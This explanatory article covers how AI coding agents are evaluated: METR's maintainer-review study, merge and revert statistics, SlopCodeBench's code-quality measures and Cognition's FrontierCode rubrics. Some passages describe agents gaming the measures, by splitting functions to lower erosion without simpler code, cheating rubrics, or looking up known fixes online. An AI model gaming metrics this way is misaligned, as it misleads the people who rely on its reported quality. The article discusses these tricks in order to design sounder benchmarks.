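The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that a project runs on every pull request. Normally, a style checker would have reported some faults to the agent before a human saw them, so METR's setup probably produced too many quality rejections. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. This favoured the agents, since many projects would reject a bug fix without a test.

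The tasks in the March study were small, with reference solutions averaging about 17 changed lines, so it provides little evidence about large features, where a reviewer has more to object to. In METR's 2025 study, which covered 18 tasks and one model, reference solutions averaged more than 500 lines, but METR's own staff reviewed the code.

The newest model tested in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and the study does not appear to have been repeated with 2026 models. The closest work is *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark that turns requirements from maintainers' review comments, such as staying compatible with older code, into separate executable tests. Many of the repairs that passed its functional tests violated these requirements. This result supports METR's finding that working code can be unacceptable, but SWE-Gate does not measure how often maintainers would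 reject a newer model's patches.

### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. That assumption would be weak if the tests often rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%). OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, however, found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

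But OpenAI had examined only tasks that its own model found hard, where unfair tests are bound to be common. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of all tasks in the benchmark were flawed, and the 82 that OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose flaws could lead to a wrong grade. METR counted an issue only if an agent wrote a patch for it that the tests wrongly rejected and a maintainer was willing to merge. A patch that fixes the bug with clumsy code but fails the tests because of an unmentioned function name does not qualify, since the maintainer would reject it too.

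A rough calculation shows that the results are consistent. A typical model in METR's study would fail about 210 of the 500 tasks. Suppose all 82 flawed tasks are among them, making up 39% of the failures, that 61% of the failed patches on flawed tasks work, which is Aggarwal and Hu's upper bound, and that maintainers would merge 40% of the working ones. Then, by METR's standard, the tests would wrongly reject 0.39 × 0.61 × 0.40, or about 10%, of failed patches. A sample of 27 failed patches would contain between two and three of these on average, but about a quarter of such samples would contain one or none.

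METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, so 3.7% is not a reliable error rate for the benchmark. Correcting for it barely changed the main results.

### Merge rates in real projects

Public repositories contain far more decisions by maintainers than METR could pay for. Microsoft's .NET team published data on 878 pull requests that Copilot's agent opened in the main .NET repository between May 2025 and March 2026. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests by agents with 6,135 by humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined files that configure servers and cloud services, and separated agents whose involvement was disclosed from "silent" ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes, comparing 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by humans that the same maintainers reviewed.

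| Study | Agents' pull requests merged | Humans' pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, .NET runtime | 67.9% | 87.1% (Microsoft staff), 79.7% (community) |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* | 76.3% (disclosed), 87.4% (silent) | 78.9% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | about 41% | about 80% |

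Most of these rates are far above the acceptance rate in METR's study, but the patches had been through more selection. Microsoft's engineers chose which tasks to give the agent and could ask for changes. Their merge rate rose from 41.7% in the first month to about 71% in early 2026, partly because they learned which tasks to assign and how to word the instructions.

Merge rates also depend on the choice of repositories. In the infrastructure study, silent agents have a higher merge rate than humans overall, but within the same repository their rate is 4.0 percentage points lower than humans', and disclosed agents' rate is 10.4 points lower. Agents evidently sent more of their work to projects that merge almost everything.

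Much of the difference between the agents' and humans' merge rates in *Merged, Not Measured* comes from who is allowed to merge. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Approved pull requests were merged at almost the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Among those without such approval, 61% of the humans' pull requests were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. In the airbyte project, someone other than the author had approved only 17 of the 162 human pull requests, but 152 were merged.

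A merge doesn't always mean that a person judged the code carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories with both human and agent authors, 57.6% of the reviewed pull requests by agents had reviews only from other agents. Maintainers also sometimes close a pull request that does what was asked. A .NET engineer asked Copilot to make the regular-expression parser reject a certain odd syntax, and it did so cleanly. The tests it had to change showed that the team had allowed the syntax on purpose, so the engineer closed both the pull request and the issue.

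### Reverts and later repairs

If reviewers let bad code through, some of it should cause problems later. The .NET team reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), too few reverts to show a difference. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports much higher revert rates within 90 days: 11.5% for humans, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Three other agents did not differ significantly from humans.

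Different definitions of a revert explain much of the gap between 0.8% and 11.5%. Microsoft searched for pull requests that named the change they were reverting. Kraishan looked for any commit that had a revert-style message and touched the original pull request's most-changed file, so some of those commits may have undone somebody else's work.

Counting reverts also misses most faults, because developers usually repair them without removing the whole change. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of receiving later fixes were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' lines of code lasted about as long as human lines but needed more corrective changes.

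Some of these comparisons depend on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Across repositories, Devin's code appeared to be modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 of the 22 when the researchers allowed for similarities among lines from the same repository. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Merged agent code does not generally seem to be discarded sooner than human code, but it may need more repairs.

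Low revert rates are compatible with METR's result because they cover only merged patches, and developers rarely revert a working change over a minor quality problem such as a repeated hard-coded number. Low rates may also reflect less careful review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers roughly doubled their output of pull requests with AI. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, but each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment.

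METR warned that maintainers' standards could shift as agents write more of the code. If they do, maintainers could accept a patch in one year's study that they would have rejected the year before. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews were becoming faster, less detailed and more permissive, even in repositories where no agents were active.

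### What a human verdict is worth

Code reviewers disagreed with one another long before AI agents began writing code. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch to the Qt software framework whose reviewers argued for five days about whether it covered enough and never agreed. In *VeeReview* (2026), human raters judged how pull requests by agents and humans combined code with checks on that code. The raters' agreement was 0.154 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between agents and humans ranged from +2 to −19 points, depending on whose labels the researchers used.

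METR's study doesn't directly measure how often maintainers agree with each other, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. But the maintainers approved only 32 of the 47 reference solutions (the 68% baseline), which limits how much agreement to expect from an automated grader. If all 47 deserved merging, a perfect grader would have agreed with the maintainers on only those 32. An LLM judge that matches a single reviewer's verdict more often than that may have learned the reviewer's preferences.

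The average over many patches is much more reliable than any single verdict. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' test-passing patches and 68% of the human-written reference solutions, and random disagreement would very rarely produce a difference that large. METR cautions against treating this difference as a comparison of AI and human ability, since the human patches had already been through review. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that a reviewer applies to every patch, and with four reviewers, one unusually strict person can shift the average.

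How much weight a rejection deserves depends partly on the stated reason. If a maintainer says a patch crashes on empty input, anyone can check by running the patch on empty input. Whether a function is too long depends on the project's standards, and two competent maintainers may disagree. Maintainers can reduce that disagreement by writing down their requirements before they see any patches, as they do for FrontierCode.

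## SlopCodeBench: measuring code quality by program analysis

A program that counts the lines in a function gives the same answer every time, unlike human reviewers. Most software projects already run such programs. A linter checks code against a list of style rules and suspicious patterns. A type checker looks for mismatches, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. Other tools measure how complicated each function is or search for duplicated code. All of these tools analyze the source code without running it, need no reference solution and cost very little.

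*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses measures of complexity and duplication to study what happens when an agent keeps building on its own code. In SWE-bench, by contrast, an agent submits one patch to a project that humans organised, so it never has to build on its own design decisions.

### Extending the same program repeatedly

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet new requirements at each later one. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text patterns. The second checkpoint adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later ones add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version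 must restructure it at the second checkpoint.

The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs. The hidden tests run the finished program without calling its internal functions, so they can't fail a solution over a function name the specification never mentioned, as the pylint test did in SWE-bench. Only the working directory carries over between checkpoints, so the agent can't see its earlier conversation and has to understand the program from the code.

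The benchmark reports three solve rates. The core rate counts a checkpoint as solved if the code passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows. The isolated rate requires the code to pass every new test at that checkpoint. The strict rate also requires it to pass all tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make it fail every later checkpoint.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, usually in their makers' harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the standard prompt, they asked for a program that meets the specification and didn't mention quality.

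### Calculating erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the function branches. The reference version of `shipping_fee` has one `if` and a complexity of 2, while the agent's version has two and a complexity of 3. Each function then gets a mass:

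mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result. The threshold of 10 follows Radon, a common analysis tool for Python.

Verbosity measures wasteful and repeated code:

Verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code ÷ all lines

A line that does both counts once. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists 205 distinct pattern rules on its *SlopCode Bench* page. One rule flags a hand-written comparison where Python's built-in `min()` would do.

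Suppose the online shop's program has grown to 80 lines, 12 of them outside any function:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout` | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| `apply_discount` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `print_receipt` | 3 | 16 | 12 |

Only `checkout` is above the threshold, so erosion is 72 ÷ 100 = 0.72. If 10 lines match a pattern, 12 are duplicates and 6 are both, verbosity is (10 + 12 − 6) ÷ 80 = 0.20.

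Now the shop wants gift wrapping, which needs three more branches. If the agent adds them to `checkout` in 13 new lines, that function's mass rises to 15 × 7 = 105 and erosion rises to 0.79. If it writes a separate 16-line function with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to about 0.62. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents tend to add to the existing function.

### How the code changes over the checkpoints

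No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints but passed the core tests on 66.8%. In an earlier version of the study, with 20 problems and 11 models, the strict solve rate fell to 0.5% by the final checkpoint, while the average cost per checkpoint almost tripled.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its `main()` function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, raising its complexity from 13 to 92. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never moved the shared logic into its own function. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication like this, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

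Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes newer models, some of them at two settings for how much they reason:

| Model and reasoning setting | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 68.4% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
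| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Newer models do not consistently write less eroded code. When Opus 5.5 reasoned more, its code was much cleaner and less eroded, but it passed fewer tests.

The strict rate has hardly moved since GPT-5.5, which is surprising given how much these models have improved elsewhere. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes pass rates on the benchmark as near saturation when measured by the share of individual tests passed, so many programs must fail only a few tests. The agent has to infer some edge cases that the specification leaves out, so some of the remaining failures could be false rejects like those in SWE-bench. An audit like OpenAI's would be needed to find out.

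Verbosity also depends on the current list of pattern rules. Snorkel AI's leaderboard now gives GPT-5.5's code a verbosity of 0.319, up from 0.269 in an older copy. The rules probably changed, because the code's erosion is the same in both versions and its share of duplicated lines fell slightly, from 0.047 to 0.044.

### Agent code and human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from the history of each.

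| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The gap in the averages is large, but the human code wasn't written to solve the same 36 problems. The agents wrote small programs from scratch, in which a single `main()` function can hold much of the complexity. The rates of decay are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the steps aren't equivalent. A checkpoint adds a set of features to a small program, whereas a step in the human data runs from one sampled commit to the next, often in a codebase so large that no single change would change the ratio much.

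Low erosion also does not identify the projects that programmers value most. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars have an average erosion of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers turned down many working patches in METR's study, scores 0.41. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

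### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tested two quality-focused prompts on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, unnecessary defensive checks, deep nesting and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told it to plan, write a simple solution and then clean it up.

The anti-slop prompt worked better on quality, lowering erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 27% to 36%. But GPT-5.5 strictly solved only 18 checkpoints with it, compared with 29 under the standard prompt. GPT-5.4 had a smaller drop, and GPT-5.3 Codex had none. With one run per prompt, some of this may be chance. Both prompts raised costs by about 12% on average. In most cases, the code started out better but still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint.

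Chapados and colleagues had more success reducing erosion by giving agents measurements while they worked. After each turn that changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the control group's final erosion was 0.696 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.530 for GLM-5.3 Flash. With the measurements, final erosion was below 0.01 for both models, and erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models tested.

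### Improving the number without improving the code

An agent can also lower erosion without simplifying the code. In the shop's program, it could split `checkout` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall from 0.72 to zero, but every branch would remain and a reader would have to follow the logic across two functions.

Chapados and colleagues checked how much of their improvement came from such splitting. In both groups, they merged functions that the program called only once back into the code that called them, then recalculated erosion. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained. This probably overcorrects, because a well-named function can make code easier to read even if the program calls it only once. Total branching also fell by 14% to 21% for these models, and verbosity improved, so some of the code did become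 simpler. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, however, total branching changed by less than 4% for two of the models, which had mostly rearranged the same logic.

Simpler structure didn't make the programs more correct. When the agents received reports on both complexity and test coverage, the share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points (95% interval from a 3.6-point fall to a 0.1-point rise). In a second statistical model, the drop was small but statistically significant.

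These agents only read the measurements. Reinforcement learning with erosion as the reward would optimize for the measure far more strongly, and a model could easily learn to split every function just before it passed the threshold.

### Whether the measures predict later problems

A proxy is still useful if it predicts something that matters. Orlanski and colleagues compared the code at each checkpoint with the agent's results at the next one:

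| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will work, and the number of lines of code predicts both outcomes better. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length made little difference. Even the result for lines of code is hard to interpret, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where requirements have also accumulated.

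Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested maintainability more directly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions that each task would later change. An agent then rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the existing tests. Finally, an agent tried to resolve each task's issue twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human-written code.

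Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Measures of complexity and size mostly did not explain which tasks went wrong. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code validated its inputs and handled errors, which neither erosion nor verbosity measures. However, the tests for each issue came from developers working with the human version. Agent code that handled an error differently could fail those tests without being harder to maintain, so part of the gap may be another case of overly strict tests.

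None of these studies compares erosion or verbosity with maintainers' decisions to merge. A typical bug fix would barely change a project's erosion. Chapados and colleagues also had agents update existing projects to their next release, and erosion in the control group changed by less than 0.001 on average, from a starting value of 0.33. To grade a single patch, a tool would have to measure only the functions that the patch changed.

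For now, the measures are better for finding code that deserves a closer look than for deciding whether an attempt passes. SlopCodeBench reports them beside its solve rates and does not combine them into one score. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) and *Super Library Agent* (2026) adopted both measures and also report them separately from test results.

*If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), a post for the software company Earendil, argues that judging sloppy code often takes human intuition and taste. Noticing some faults takes only knowledge of the project. A complexity check would miss the duplicated 50 in `shipping_fee` because the function's complexity is far below 10, and a duplicate detector would miss it because it looks for repeated code, not repeated values. A reviewer who knows the shop has a named constant for its free-shipping minimum would notice the problem at once.

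## FrontierCode: tests, scope checks and maintainers' rubrics in one score

Cognition launched FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks for it from their own repositories and wrote down in advance what a patch must do before they would merge it. Programs check some of these criteria, and language models check others. In METR's study, which Lu and colleagues cite as one reason for building the benchmark, a maintainer had to read every patch. FrontierCode needs a maintainer only to build each task, which takes more than 40 hours.

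The first version had 150 tasks from 36 repositories. For each task, the agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It must infer the rest from the code. Maintainers based the tasks on chains of pull requests or on free-form requests, so a task need not match any single change in the project's history. The reference patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but the tasks are harder for agents because their patches must also meet the quality criteria.

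### Six ways to check a patch

As in SWE-bench, hidden tests check behaviour, and all of them must pass. For the online shop, one test would check that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free.

Other criteria pass if a shell command exits with code 0. These check that the project builds, the linter passes and existing features still work. METR's maintainers worked without such checks. FrontierCode gives the agent guidelines on how to build and check the project, so an agent that submits badly formatted code has ignored an instruction.

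In a reverse test, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. The shop agent's test for an 80-euro order passes on the broken code, so it doesn't meet this criterion, but a test for a 50-euro order would. FrontierCode's instructions, unlike METR's, ask for such tests.

Tests for new features meet this criterion easily, because any test that calls a function missing from the old code will fail there, whatever else it checks. A wrong test can fail there too, such as one that expects shipping for a 50-euro order to cost 3 euros. The criterion is therefore most informative for bug fixes, and a careful grader would also run the agent's tests on the finished patch.

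For complex tasks, FrontierCode uses adapted tests. An ordinary hidden test can reject a good patch because a function has an unexpected name, as happened with pylint's `get_annotation`. A tool called mutagent tries to prevent this by having a language model edit the reference tests to fit the agent's implementation. If an agent renamed `shipping_fee` to `delivery_cost`, the model would change the name in the test and keep the check that a 50-euro order ships free. The model can edit the application code instead.

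The adapted tests are reliable only if the edits are correct. If the model changes the expected fee along with the function's name, a wrong patch can pass. If it edits the application code too freely, it may repair the agent's bug. If it overlooks a difference in naming, a correct patch still fails. Such mistakes do happen, as when one of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened SWE-bench tests accepted a made-up location for pylint. Mutagent's task is easier because it should change only superficial details, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often it makes mistakes. They could measure its false accepts by running it on patches they know are wrong and counting how many pass.

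Scope checks limit what a patch may change. A maintainer can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete. Scope checks can also limit the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code and the number of files. A program checks all of these, so the result is the same every time. A language model can make finer distinctions, such as whether a change stays within one part of a file, like a single function. The shop patch with its three reformatted files would fail a simple file check. Size limits are riskier because a good solution the maintainer did not foresee may need more lines.

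Finally, an LLM judge reads the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed) and scores it against a written instruction. The patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a set threshold. Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a program can check, and use the judge for questions such as whether the code is readable or follows the project's preferred architecture. A judge could catch the duplicated 50 in `shipping_fee` if the maintainer had written a criterion for it.

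### From criteria to a score

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a gating criterion. The score of an attempt is then:

- 0, if the attempt fails any gating criterion
- otherwise, the weight of the criteria it meets ÷ the weight of all criteria

A rubric for the shop task might look like this:

| Criterion | Method | Gating? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-euro order ships free | Hidden test | Yes | 4 |
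| The build and the existing tests succeed | Shell command | Yes | 2 |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | Reverse test | Yes | 1 |
| Only the shipping code and its tests change | Scope check | Yes | 1 |
| The code uses the named minimum | LLM judge | No | 2 |

The agent's original patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing, which would be worth 6 of the 10 points, but it scores 0 because its new test is useless and it reformats unrelated files. A second attempt that leaves those files alone and tests a 50-euro order, but still repeats the number 50, would pass with a score of 0.8. The reference solution, with a suitable test, scores 1.

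FrontierCode reports a pass rate and a score for each model. The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every gating criterion. The score is the average over all attempts, with failed attempts counted as zero. If five attempts at the shop task score 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, the pass rate is 60% and the score is 52%. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives 0.87, the average score of the passing attempts.

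The score can never exceed the pass rate. Most published FrontierCode results are scores, so a model listed at 45% passes at least 45% of its attempts and probably more. Two models with the same score can also differ in a way that matters to users, since one may pass more often but write less tidy code when it does.

In version 1.0, Cognition ran each model five times at every available reasoning setting, averaged the five results, and reported the setting with the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but choosing the best setting brings a little of it back and favours models with many settings. If a model has four equally good settings and chance typically moves each average by a point, reporting the best one raises the model's score by about a point.

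### Two patches that behave identically

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to send them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. This function adds the prefix "warning:" and always writes to standard error, the output channel that programs use for messages about problems. Some of the warnings run over several lines. With an invented message, a patch that satisfies the maintainer prints them like this:

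```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only with old tools.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently took another approach:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with old tools.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error, so users see the same text either way. But the second version fails a gating criterion and scores 0 because it relies on `LOG_WARNING()` always writing to `std::cerr`. If a maintainer later makes the function write to a log file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

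Tests of the program's current output can't distinguish the two patches, but a test could if it redirected `LOG_WARNING()` and checked that the whole message goes to the new destination. The criterion is more than a matter of taste because a plausible future change would break only one of the patches.

It is harder to say whether the fault deserves a zero. The task description requires the agent to use the function for every warning, which could reasonably mean the whole message, but it doesn't mention multi-line messages. A human contributor who made this mistake would probably get a short comment and fix it in minutes, but the agent gets no comment and its patch scores the same as one that doesn't compile. The pass rate is best understood as the share of first submissions that need no essential changes.

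### Attacking the rubric before using it

FrontierCode's task authors must test their own graders. An author first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for other ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid.

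The next step is to score four calibration solutions, which should receive scores spread between 0 and 100%. This step is needed because a weighted rubric, unlike a pass-or-fail test suite, can rank two working patches in the wrong order. If a clumsy solution outscores an elegant one, the author has to change the criteria or their weights.

An experienced lead then reviews the task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher does a final review with the lead and the author. For a random subset of tasks, researchers also write solutions to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

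This is much more checking than the tests in SWE-bench received, but the author already knows the rubric when writing the alternative solution, and it's hard to invent a good solution that violates criteria you have just written. Independent engineers tried out the repaired SWE-Bench Pro instructions. FrontierCode's closest equivalent is the researchers' own attempts at only some of the tasks.

Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors, but they describe it in two ways. At the top of their announcement, they say FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, they say FrontierCode produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and they define misclassification to include false rejects. Both statements could be true, but that would be quite a coincidence. A chart compares the benchmarks' rates of both kinds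 of error, and the only method they give is "analysis of agent trajectories", meaning the logs of attempts. They do not say how many attempts they analysed, who decided which verdicts were wrong, or whether the standard was correctness or mergeability.

The two versions of the claim have different implications, because a grader can reduce false positives just by being strict. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts deserve to pass. A lenient grader passes all 30 along with 10 bad ones, while a strict grader passes 15 of the good ones and 2 bad ones. The strict grader has 80% fewer false positives but makes 17 errors in total, compared with the lenient grader's 10. FrontierCode's many gating criteria make it a strict grader, so a reduction in false positives alone would be weak evidence of its overall accuracy.

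### Version 1.1 and the internet

The tasks are private, but the repositories are public, and often so is the code that solved the original problem. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that agents with open internet access can look up known fixes in such cases. Under version 1.1, in use by July 2026, agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution scores 0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

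Scores from versions 1.0 and 1.1 are not comparable. Lu and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 34.3% on Main, the 100 hardest tasks. A month later, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported 46.5% for the same model on the Main set of version 1.1. Setting flagged runs to zero can only lower a score, so something else must explain the rise. Cognition may have repaired some criteria or run the model in better agent software, or the model may have benefited from reading documentation online.

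### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Cognition released a larger and stricter version in October 2026. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security patches and performance improvements. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1. The tasks also have 43% more gating criteria, and each added criterion could reject good work by mistake.

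The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. Cognition uses the word to mean meeting correctness requirements that the instructions don't state but that an agent can infer from them and from the existing code. For example, a task may report a bug in one part of the program when a parallel part has the same bug. In the shop, the customer complained only about standard shipping, but a separate function for express delivery might also use `>` where it needs `>=`. A careful engineer would look for the same mistake elsewhere and fix both functions.

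A thoroughness criterion can look much like what OpenAI counted as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, such as the SymPy task's tests for two problems that its description left out. Cognition's definition requires that an agent could have found the unstated problem. A grader can fairly expect an agent to notice a repeated `>`, but not to know about a decision that the developers made in a discussion the agent can't see. The maintainer has to judge the cases in between, and someone who already knows the answer may overestimate how obvious it is.

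Thoroughness can also conflict with the scope checks. If the maintainer's list of permitted files omits the one for express delivery, an agent that fixes the second bug will fail for editing that file. The authors' alternative solutions should expose some of these conflicts, but only if an author thinks of the wider fix.

Other benchmarks avoid the problem by stating their requirements. Cognition contrasts FrontierCode with a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The task description lists features the agent can leave out and requires the result to run at least 5,000 times faster than the original. Dan and colleagues also stated requirements explicitly when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierCode's short descriptions test whether an agent can work out what a user wants, but they make false rejects more likely.

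Cognition also checked the reference solutions more closely. In version 2.0, the reference differs from the change the project merged upstream in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. The reviews often found edge cases that the upstream code handled wrongly. One agent working on the audit found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

METR adjusted its scores because maintainers had rejected some merged reference solutions, whereas Cognition revised its reference solutions. With these revisions, an agent that finds and copies the upstream change may still fail.

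The revisions suggest that FrontierCode's standard is sometimes higher than the one the projects applied when they merged the original code. How much higher is unclear, because some references may differ from upstream only in small details, or only because a task combines several pull requests. Grading the upstream change for each task that has one would measure the difference. If 30% of those changes failed, nobody should expect an agent to score close to 100%, and developers would have a baseline like METR's 68% for judging the agent's score.

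### Scores in autumn 2026

The October figures below come from the release of version 2.0. Most of the November figures come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which presents the company's newest coding model. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0, October | Version 2.0, November |
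|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | – |
| SWE-2.1 (Cognition) | – | – | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | – |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
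| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | – |

The stricter version 2.0 lowered the two leading models' scores by about 10 points and the other six models' scores by 19 to 27. The eight models had been within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but were spread over 28 points on version 2.0. With larger gaps, chance is less likely to decide the ranking.

Small differences still deserve little weight. Opus 5.5 gained 1.8 points between October and November, and the other three models with scores in both months gained between 0.2 and 1 point. The scores also depend on the harness, and Epoch AI notes that the models in version 1.1 run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

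### Private tasks from a company that trains coding models

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents outsiders from auditing them. Researchers found the false accepts and false rejects in SWE-bench because they could read its tests and rerun them on agents' patches. With FrontierCode, they can examine only the few examples that Cognition publishes. Epoch AI lists the version 1.1 results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so its page isn't an independent check. Cognition has opened the evaluation to other model developers, but outside researchers would need the tasks, the patches and the verdicts on each criterion to estimate an error rate.

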